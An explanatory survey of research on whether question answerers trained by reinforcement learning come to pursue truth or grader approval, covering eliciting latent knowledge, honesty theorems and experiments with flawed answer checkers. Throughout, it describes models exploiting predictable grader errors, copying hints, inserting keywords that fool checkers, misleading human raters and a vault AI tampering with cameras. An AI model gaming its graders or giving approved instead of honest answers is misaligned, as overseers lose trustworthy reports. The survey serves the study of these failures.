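# Grader approval versus truth as the objective of question answerers trained by reinforcement learning

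## How question answerers are trained by reward, and what they might learn to pursue

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models apply it late in training. The model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and usually a shorter stage in which it imitates good answers. A pretrained model may respond to a question with a correct answer, a popular misconception or more questions, since all of these follow questions in real documents. Rewarding some responses over others is a large part of what turns such a model into a system that answers people. Through this training, the model might learn to aim for correct answers, or for answers that the person or program scoring them will approve.

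The difference matters a good deal for *oracles*, the AI safety term for AI systems whose only job is to answer questions. Much of an oracle's appeal depends on the assumption, often unstated, that its answers report what it believes. If that assumption is false, even a well-informed oracle's answers may depend very little on what it knows, and may show only what kind of answer scored well in training.

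### The training loop

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the procedure as a loop. The model receives a prompt and samples responses to it. A *grader*, which can be a program, a person or another model, gives each response a number. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with higher numbers become likelier, and the loop starts again with new prompts. Formally, training looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

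$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents a full run of this kind. Its developers dropped the drift penalty and had the model answer each question several times. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward. If the grader accepts three of eight answers, giving those a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.375. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of +0.625 and each rejected one −0.375, and the update makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all eight get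 the same grade, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the developers filter such groups out. The grade is the only fact about an answer that enters this calculation, so whether the answer was true, or whether the model had any grounds for it, affects the update only through what the grader noticed.

A model also has to produce an answer before the grader can reward it. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce one film quotation, with a reward only for the complete string. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after about 40 steps without progress, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Partial credit for near misses can avoid this problem, but training a question answerer with all-or-nothing grades mostly selects among answers the model already gave occasionally.

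### Checkers, raters and judges

Three kinds of grader are in common use, and the training takes its name from the grader.

A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier report from the same institute, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an answer earns a fixed reward if it passes the checker and zero otherwise. In the *Olmo 3* run, the checker for mathematics tidies up the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, and the checker for code runs a set of test cases. The word "verifiable" slightly overstates what these checks establish. For several of the code datasets, an automated pipeline rewrote the problem and generated both a solution and the tests. The developers kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. A program that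 passes the remaining tests matches the generated solution's outputs on those inputs, which is good evidence that the program is correct but doesn't guarantee it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training based on the scores that people, called *raters*, give to answers. The training loop runs millions of times, so a person can't rate every answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers instead collect ratings on a set of outputs, train a separate reward model to imitate those ratings, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. This process involves three quantities. $R^*$ is what the developers want, such as correctness. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating that a person gives, often in a hurry and with a known bias toward assertive, flattering or long answers. $R^{\text{train}}$ is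 the reward model's estimate of that rating. Training raises $R^{\text{train}}$ directly, and raises the other two only to the extent that they increase with it.

A *judge* is a language model that scores answers. Training on its scores is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Olmo 3* used a judge to score open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. The judge scored answers to about a fifth of the run's roughly 105,000 prompts, and checkers scored the rest. A single model can therefore learn from several graders at once, each of which misses different errors.

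### Truthful answers and honest answers

"Telling the truth" can mean being truthful or being honest, and training on grades can produce one without the other. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines both terms for single answers. An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it states the value the model considers most probable, given its information. An honest answer can therefore be one the model considers probably wrong. If a model puts 40% on one candidate, 35% on another and 25% on a third, the honest answer is the first, although the model gives it a 60% chance of being wrong.

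A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, separates the two neatly. Guards question a prisoner about where his comrade Gris is hiding. The prisoner believes that Gris is with his cousins, and to mislead the guards he says that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris, as it happens, is in the cemetery. The prisoner's answer was truthful and dishonest. Had he named the cousins' house, his answer would have been honest and false. (Philosophers often use "truthful" for a statement that the speaker believes, as the encyclopedia entry does, so the word needs watching across literatures.)

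Truthfulness is easier to measure than honesty, because measuring it takes only the answer and the facts. Measuring honesty requires some access to what the model believes, and it isn't settled that "belief" is the right word for what a language model has. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. They ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Then they compare the belief with what the model states under a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy of belief correlated strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty correlated negatively with it (−0.60). The models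 are old now, but this result is a good reason not to read a high score on a factual benchmark as a sign of honesty, which Ren and colleagues say developers often do.

The method has a limit that matters for oracles, because it infers what a model believes from its answers to neutral questions. A model that seeks approval even on those questions would give the same approved answer in both conditions, so it would be counted as honest.

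### One question with four answers

Suppose one question in a training set is when the Eiffel Tower opened, and another is when the iron bridge opened at Orsby, an invented town.

| Aim of the answer | Eiffel Tower | Orsby bridge | Where the Orsby answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be true | 1889 | 1874 | The bridge opened in 1874 |
| State what the model believes | 1889 | 1871 | Work on the bridge began in 1871, and most of the pretraining text mentions only that date |
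| Pass the checker | 1889 | 1847 | Whoever typed the answer key swapped two digits |
| Convince a rater | 1889 | 1882 | The answer quotes an invented newspaper report of the opening, and the rater has no time to look it up |

Most questions in a decent training set are like the one about the Eiffel Tower. The model knows the answer, the answer key lists it, and a rater recognises it as correct. If a training set had 990 questions like that and 10 like the one about Orsby, all graded by the checker, a model would score 99% whether it always gave the true answer, always stated its belief, or always wrote whatever a rater would find convincing. A model that always matched the key would score 100%. The score therefore can't distinguish the first three policies, and the only policy that scores higher does so by copying the key's mistakes.

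Some of those mistakes are easier to learn than others. A model can't predict a typing slip from the question about Orsby, so unless one of its sampled answers happens to be 1847, every answer in the group gets zero and the model doesn't learn the error. But if the error is systematic, because the key's compiler always took the date from the same unreliable almanac, a model could learn the pattern and apply it to bridges it wasn't trained on.

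Correcting the errors in the answer key would remove the incentive to copy them, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a human engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the model could fit the training data perfectly either by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. The two policies would give different answers only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to catch. A model with the second policy is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer its grader would call correct, regardless of what the model itself believes.

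### What the reward reinforces and what the model acts on

Reading the table as a list of goals and asking which of them training installs confuses two questions that need different evidence. The first is which answers the reward makes more likely, which we can mostly determine from the grades and a record of which answers the model sampled. The second is what the trained model represents and acts on when it answers. The grades aren't enough to determine this, because a model can produce a well-graded answer for many different reasons.

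The best-known case for distinguishing reward from what a model learns to pursue comes from Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner thinks the common description of reinforcement learning as producing agents that want reward gets the mechanism wrong. Reward is a number that the algorithm uses to update a network, and the update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is mostly processing the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens things like "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". A thought such as "this will get the button pressed" grows stronger only if it was already there and helped to produce the action. In Turner's words, reward "does not automatically spawn thoughts about reward". A model could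 collect nearly all the available reward without any representation of it.

Turner argues that training that selects for high reward selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward, so it won't necessarily produce models that pursue reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but humans mostly pursue other things.

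If Turner's argument is right, a question answerer rewarded for writing "1889" may get better at recalling dates without having any concept of an answer key. But its answers won't necessarily be true, because the same mechanism could make a model more assertive if raters liked assertive answers, even if the model had no concept of a rater. The argument would remove one explanation for wrong answers that score well, which is that the model seeks the grader's approval, but training could still produce such answers.

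Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that once a model understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to do the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first policy. Steve Byrnes, another commenter, replied that the task and the reward may coincide almost perfectly early in training. By the time they diverge, the model may already care about the task and avoid experiences that would change this. The outcome depends heavily on how often the grader's judgments differ from what the task requires. If small, predictable differences are everywhere, as they probably are with human raters, the pressure Christiano describes continues throughout training.

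Turner's caveats also matter more for language models than for rubbish robots. The essay covers one family of algorithms, model-free policy gradient methods, and Turner says it doesn't analyse what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model's pretraining text covers exams, marking schemes and very likely reinforcement learning itself. Thoughts about graders may therefore be available from the first step, which makes the assumption that they are absent at the start much harder to rely on.

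Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, accommodate both positions by asking which motives would lead a model to behave in ways that training then strengthens. A motive to get reward qualifies, as does a patchwork of narrower motives (pass the tests here, flatter the user there) if together they cover the training tasks. A long-term aim unrelated to the task also qualifies if the model earns reward in order to keep its influence. The motive the developers intended earns the maximum reward only when the reward has no flaws. Mallen and Shlegeris don't think this rules out the intended motive, because training stops well short of the maximum and many models probably never find the available exploits. Wide variety in the training tasks should favour the motive to get reward over the patchwork, since a model that works out what the grader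 will reward can handle a task it has no habit for. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that a competent reward-seeker in a new situation will look for new ways to get reward, whereas a model with a patchwork of habits tuned to old tasks probably won't.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept Turner's point that a model can get high reward without having any concept of reward, and build their definition of *reward-seeking* around it. A model is reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker and a model that simply does as intended give the same output, so both answer 1889. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what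 the model believes about the grader, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

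## What can be proved about training on graded answers

A model trained on a fully correct answer key could learn either to report its beliefs or to predict its grades. Christiano, Cotra and Xu analyzed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), before training against checkers became common and for a different kind of system. They asked how to make a model that predicts what a camera will show also report what it knows about events off camera. Later work turned parts of their argument into theorems, but how much those theorems imply about language models depends heavily on their assumptions.

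### The translator and the simulator

The 2021 report uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI is built around a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and some would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, even though the predicted video would look fine. But the predictor could hardly get such a video right without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state, so in some sense it has the information the owner needs.

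An obvious remedy is to attach a second output to the predictor, a *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can grade its answers reliably only when they can tell what happened, so the training set consists of easy cases, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is blatant. The developers hope that the reporter will still answer correctly in harder cases.

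Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer the easy cases perfectly. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion. After a theft that leaves no trace on camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

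The two reporters have the same loss on the easy cases, so the loss does not favour either one. If people make any mistakes in labelling the training set, the simulator has a lower loss because it copies them.

Harder training cases, labeled by a better grader, rule out reporters that simulate weaker graders but not one that simulates the better grader. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result knowing the plan. A reporter that imitates the onlookers would get these cases wrong, but one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would get them right, because it could check for all hundred camera vulnerabilities that a person might exploit, while an onlooker might think of only three. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

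### A causal diagram of question answering

Friedl and colleagues make this argument precise with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow means that one thing directly influences another, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent can see the variable the arrow comes from.

The running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question $Q$ and a report with three measurements, temperature ($M_1$), rainfall ($M_2$) and wind speed ($M_3$), and it chooses an answer $D$. Arrows run from the question and the measurements to $D$. Whether the sun was shining, $Y$, affects the measurements, so arrows run from $Y$ to each of them. But no instrument records sunshine, so no arrow runs from $Y$ to $D$ or to the reward $U$. The developers can reward a correct temperature,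 since they can look it up in the report, but they can't directly reward a correct answer about sunshine, which is *latent* for them, meaning that they don't observe it.

The framework uses two models of the same environment. $\mathcal{M}^*$ describes how the world actually works, and $\mathcal{M}^A$ describes how the agent believes it works. A truthful answer gives the actual value of $Y$, and an honest answer gives the value that is most probable under $\mathcal{M}^A$, given what the agent sees.

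An honest speaker can say something false either because they lack information or because their model of the world is wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with honest football referees. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats their call on an occasion when they are wrong. Nobody in the same position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but overrules a correct call because the referee believes someone has bribed them.

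For an agent with enough information and enough skill, the gap closes (Theorem 4.1). The proof builds on an earlier theorem by two of the paper's co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, about agents that keep choosing well when circumstances change. For example, if the wind gauge jams at "no wind" and the reward depends on the real wind, a capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other measurements. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that loses little reward under any such change must have learned an accurate causal model, with errors that shrink as the lost reward shrinks. Suppose the agent's observations determine the answer, so that $\mathcal{M}^*$ gives the right value a probability of 1. As $\mathcal{M}^A$ approaches $\mathcal{M}^*$, the agent's probability for the right value approaches 1. By the time it passes one half, the right value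 is the agent's best guess, so stating its best guess is the same policy as stating the truth.

The condition on information is stronger than it sounds. Friedl and colleagues call it being "in a position to correctly guess", but they prove that it requires the evidence to make the answer certain. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the model from the earlier example, which put 40%, 35% and 25% on three candidates. Rewarding true answers still favours honesty in that case, for a simpler reason. If the grader always knows the truth, the first candidate earns 0.40 on average and the others earn 0.35 and 0.25. (It also earns more than admitting ignorance, which earns nothing under such grading, so the same rule rewards guessing.)

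### Grader errors that a model can predict

Friedl and colleagues then drop the assumption that the grader is infallible. They add the grader to the diagram as a variable $E$, the answer that the grader takes to be correct given what it can see. The reward is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. The grader makes a *learnable* mistake if, given what the agent sees, the most probable value of $E$ differs from the most probable value of $Y$. When that happens in training, an agent that always chooses optimally will give the grader's answer, because doing so gets the most reward. Theorem 5.1 states that if the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

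For example, an answer key to 1,000 questions might be wrong on 50 of them, all about bridges, because the almanac behind it lists the year work began instead of the year of opening. If two models know all the true answers, an honest one scores 950 and an evaluation simulator, which predicts the key's answers, scores 1,000. If someone corrects the key, both score 1,000. If the 50 errors are instead random typos, the true answer is still the best prediction of the key's answer to every question, so both models give the true answers and score 950.

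| Answer key | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 errors that the model can predict | 950 | 1,000 |
| No errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 errors that nobody can predict | 950 | 950 |

Errors can also be partly predictable. Suppose the almanac is wrong about 40 bridges in 100, and nothing in the question reveals which. Always giving the year work began earns 40 points and always giving the year of opening earns 60, so the honest policy still scores higher. If the almanac is wrong about 60 in 100, the honest policy scores lower, and the simulator gives the wrong year even for the 40 bridges that the almanac has right.

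A much smaller bias can change the answer of a model that is unsure of the truth. The model in the earlier example puts 40% on the first candidate and 35% on the second. If the grader credits the second candidate instead of the first in one of every ten cases where the first is correct, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second earns 0.39. The model then earns more by giving the answer it considers less likely to be true. The same bias would make no difference on easy questions, but people most want an oracle for hard ones.

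Theorem 5.1 is about a model's answers and doesn't establish the psychology behind them. A model that states its beliefs on every topic except bridges, where it has learned the habit of giving the year work began, also scores 1,000. It gives the same answers as the simulator throughout training and qualifies as dishonest under the theorem, but it needn't contain any representation of the grader, and it might well be honest on new topics. The theorem is therefore consistent with Turner's distinction between what reward reinforces and what a model pursues.

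Theorem 5.2 covers the corrected key. If the grader never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it, and the training procedure does not favor one agent over another when both do equally well on the training questions, then the procedure may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof uses two reward functions, one for giving the true answer and one for matching the grader. The same policies are optimal for both in training, but in the situation where the grader errs, any policy that is optimal for one does badly on the other. Training may therefore produce an agent that pursues the second.

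The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible but gives no probability for it, and training could also produce an honest agent.

Economists have long known ways to make honesty the best strategy, but the theorem still applies. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, you do best by bidding what the object is worth to you. This works only if the auctioneer sells the object. But nobody rewards an oracle's individual answers once it is in use, so its training has to leave it honest even when no reward depends on honesty.

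### What a checker's verdicts leave out

The theorems above describe agents that have finished learning. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens along the way when the grader is a checker with fixed flaws. They divide a model's answers into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error. The quantity that training maximises is the probability of acceptance,

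$$p = p_G + p_H .$$

Only the sum matters. If a model replaced all its correct answers with accepted errors, the objective wouldn't change. (A penalty for drifting from the starting model does affect the mix, because at the optimum it preserves the starting proportions among accepted answers to each question.)

Now let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that $p_G = p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training,

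$$\dot{p}_G = (1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q}.$$

The first term is the correctness gained as more answers are accepted, and the second is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. In the idealised training that Moya and colleagues study, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, $p$ never falls. Reward rises while correctness falls during some stretch of a run if and only if $p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$ at some moment. For instance, a model with 60% of its answers accepted and 30% of those wrong is correct 42% of the time. If acceptance rises to 80% and the wrong share to 40%, correctness rises to 48%. If the wrong share rises to 50% instead, correctness falls to 40% for the same gain in reward.

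The share can change even though the checker rewards both kinds of answer equally. The simplest case has one question and three possible answers (a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one), each with its own adjustable parameter. In this case, the log of the ratio $p_H/p_G$ changes at the rate $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$. Whichever accepted answer is already more common grows relative to the other, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more. In a real network the answers also share parameters, and an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. In simulations on a small artificial task, both reward and correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

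Developers can't tell from the training logs alone whether the checker is accepting wrong answers. The checker would give the same verdicts whether every accepted answer was correct or some were wrong, so the model would sample the same answers, make the same updates and leave the same records. An alarm computed from those records would go off equally often in either case. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without putting correct answers at risk. These limits apply to guarantees that must hold whichever answers are correct. Someone who has information about the task beyond the checker's verdicts can often rule out some of the possibilities.

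An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to compute a correction that pushes the model away from the audited errors, and they remove any component of it that would change how fast acceptance is rising. Acceptance is the sum of correct answers and accepted errors, so any decrease in accepted errors due to the correction is matched by an equal increase in correct answers. They prove that this works if the audits cover all the accepted errors the model produces and the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards errors.

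They also tried it on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The 2.2% doesn't show how badly ordinary training usually goes, because the shortcut was in every prompt and the model had been trained on it before the run started. The result with a quarter of the answers audited is more encouraging, because the proof assumed that all of them would be.

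These audits were always right, though, and nobody can supply such audits for questions too hard for anyone to check. Auditing can remove the incentive to copy a checker's predictable errors. But an auditor is just a better grader for some of the answers, so a model that predicts the auditor's verdicts would do as well as an honest one wherever the auditor is right, as in Theorem 5.2.

### How far the assumptions hold

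Theorem 5.1 depends on agents being optimal. The honest model that scored 950 out of 1,000 gives up 5% of the available reward, which a real agent can do but an optimal one can't. Whether a real agent ends up honest depends on how many predictable errors the grader makes and how strongly training favours honest models for other reasons. If those other reasons were worth 20 of the 1,000 questions, training would favour the honest model when the grader made 10 predictable errors, but not when it made 50.

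Christiano and colleagues similarly reckon in an appendix that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The training sets of current question answerers probably have far higher error rates. The appendix lists possible ways to ease the requirement, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative, or finding the few examples with an outsized influence on the model and relabelling them more carefully.

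Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also apply only when the answer cannot affect its own grade by changing the rest of the world. They do not cover, for example, a forecast of a bank run that depositors read and act on before anyone grades it. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension of the underlying result to such cases.

The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Without shared variables, the definition of honesty fails and the theorems don't apply. The assumption is harmless for questions about when bridges opened. But Christiano and colleagues worried about predictors that represent the world so differently from people that no simple function of their internal state corresponds to "the diamond is in the room". Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside and concede that it may be hard even to define honesty for a question that corresponds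 to nothing in the agent's model. Shared variables are more plausible for a language model than for a video predictor, because a language model learns mostly from human writing, but they aren't guaranteed.

The weakest assumption is indifference, which only Theorem 5.2 needs. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, it holds if, as far as the developers can tell, training could produce either agent. Actual training procedures, though, are surely more likely to produce some models than others that fit the data equally well. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to updating a prior, where the prior is the set of tendencies a model would have anyway and the evidence is how well each tendency scores. On this view, if two policies score the same, training doesn't change their relative odds, which depend only on the prior.

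### The preferences that training already has

A preference for simplicity might favour a translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, over a human simulator, which needs a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity for this reason but concluded that it wouldn't always work. The model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, so past some point the simulator is simpler. A predictor trained on human behaviour also already has a model of people, which the reporter could reuse. This applies especially to pretrained language models.

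A penalty on computation seemed more promising to them because the simulator has to work through a person's whole chain of inference to answer one question, while the translator can often reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They found a counterexample to this too, in which the inferences needed for the training questions are too easy to give the translator an advantage, but they couldn't rule out that a well-chosen dataset would avoid it.

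In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where the three wrote their report, offered prizes for other people's proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main families. One family would penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a fake picture of the room, a little faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. At that attempt the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays "stolen". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes what it describes, so the translator's answers would jump as well.

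A proposal in this exercise failed if anyone could describe one plausible world where it would not work, however unlikely that world was. This standard is reasonable for a method that has to work on systems far more capable than their overseers. But we have to measure which reporter ordinary training tends to find, because the counterexamples provide almost no evidence about it.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of two families of open models from many points in their pretraining. In one test, the prompt listed labeled statements that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to label statements where appearance and truth conflict, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned to track what sounds true would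 fail. Over pretraining, the models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. In a related test, after three sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, a model with 32 billion parameters had to solve a fourth whose answer wasn't 4. It was right 81% of the time after pretraining on 2.17 trillion tokens of text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

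A hurried rater would accept roughly what sounds true, so these results bear on which policy reinforcement learning starts from. They suggest that pretraining does give a model a preference, but that the preference can depend on when the developers happen to stop. The starting point also affected what later training produced. Wen and colleagues gave the same general post-training to two copies of one model, one that had done well on the tests and one that had done badly. Afterward, the copy that had done well resisted 53% of attempts to draw out harmful replies by writing their opening words, and the other resisted 21%. They didn't test whether the two copies differed in honesty after training on graded answers.

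*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports training a model without a grader, using labels that the model had generated itself. On one task where pretrained models far outperform people, the result was 80% accurate, as good as training on the correct labels, while human annotators were about 60% accurate. A model trained to predict those annotators' labels would have done much worse, so on this task, what the model had learned in pretraining was a better guide than human grades. But the method works only if the property that the developers want is already salient to the model. It failed on a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no information about this preference.

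Truth doesn't always stand out either. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are, because no feature in those datasets is more conspicuous than truth. They built some datasets where another feature is more conspicuous, some with unbalanced training examples, and some that include questions with no well-defined answer. They tried both label-free training and training on easy questions in the hope of good answers to hard ones, the strategy the SmartVault example was designed to test. No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining techniques recovered only part of the lost performance.

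## Training runs against answer checkers with known errors

The theorems about flawed graders describe agents that always choose optimally, which language models don't. To see how language models behave, experimenters use a flawed checker to reward a model during training and also score its answers with a stricter test that doesn't affect training. When the reward rises faster than the stricter score, the model is getting some of its reward from wrong answers that the checker accepts.

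A gap of this kind doesn't on its own show that training taught the model to exploit the checker. A model that writes buggy programs before training will still write some afterwards, and some of those will pass weak tests. The accepted errors are *inherited* from the starting model if wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers throughout training, and *amplified* by training if that share grows. Experiments published in 2026 found both inherited and amplified errors.

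### The same exercises with two sets of tests

The most careful evidence for inheritance comes from Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of programming exercises. Each exercise asks for a short Python function and comes with about three tests. A later project, MBPP+, generated about a hundred more tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises, rewarding it in some runs for passing the original tests and in others for passing the extra ones. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with the same exercises and settings. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, specifying that a loss of ability smaller than 1.5 percentage points would count as benign.

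The models rewarded by the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training than the others. On exercises they hadn't trained on, graded by the extra tests, they finished 0.20 points behind, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on that gap. Almost all of the additional reward was therefore inflation, and it did little measurable damage. The result rules out a large loss in a small training run, but training improved scores on these exercises by only about two or three points, so a loss of 0.75 would be a sizeable part of that gain.

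The extra tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned reward on the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found real bugs in 47.57% of them (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Others had failed because an extra test was defective or used an input that the exercise didn't allow. An earlier version of the audit rules had put the figure at 68.84%, which is a good reason for caution about any study that treats its stricter test as the truth.

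If the models had been learning to exploit the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests should have grown, but it barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also sampled programs from untrained models on 11 exercises with persistent accepted errors. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'. Sixteen programs per exercise from the untrained model predicted fairly well which exercises would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Two other small models gave similar results, and the share still didn't grow when Zhang trained them for 800 steps. For one of the two, however, the experiment would probably have missed a four-point rise.

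The reward did sometimes favour wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups where the original tests accepted at least one program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. But a model probably had little to generalise from, because the errors were more scattered than systematic. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, and a bug that gets past three tests in one exercise is unlikely to get past the tests in another.

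### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow training down. Errors tied to particular questions, like those in MBPP, lower accuracy gradually or have little effect. Severe failures come from errors that a model can trigger by what it writes in its answer.

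Random checker errors do little harm to training because no kind of wrong answer benefits from them consistently. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), a model trained on programming tasks reached a peak score of 0.892 when the checker accepted 5% of incorrect programs and rejected 5% of correct ones. The peak was 0.869 when both rates were 30%, though each figure comes from a single run.

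In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of the third kind in a checker for decimal arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started from a perfect checker and added one flaw at a time. One version accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" version and 0.6% with the "python" version.

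The two words had different effects because of the text that tends to accompany them. Models trained with the first flaw opened with "Certainly!" and then did the sum, mostly correctly. Their accuracy stopped improving once every answer in a group contained the word, since equal grades within a group provide no training signal. Models trained with the second flaw began to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, so the number they gave was arbitrary. Training had rewarded this over working out the sum, and the models lost the ability to do the task.

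The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the result. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse with a checker that initially accepted very few wrong answers. They also found that a checker that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer could cause collapse, while one that accepted them evenly but made more errors caused only a plateau.

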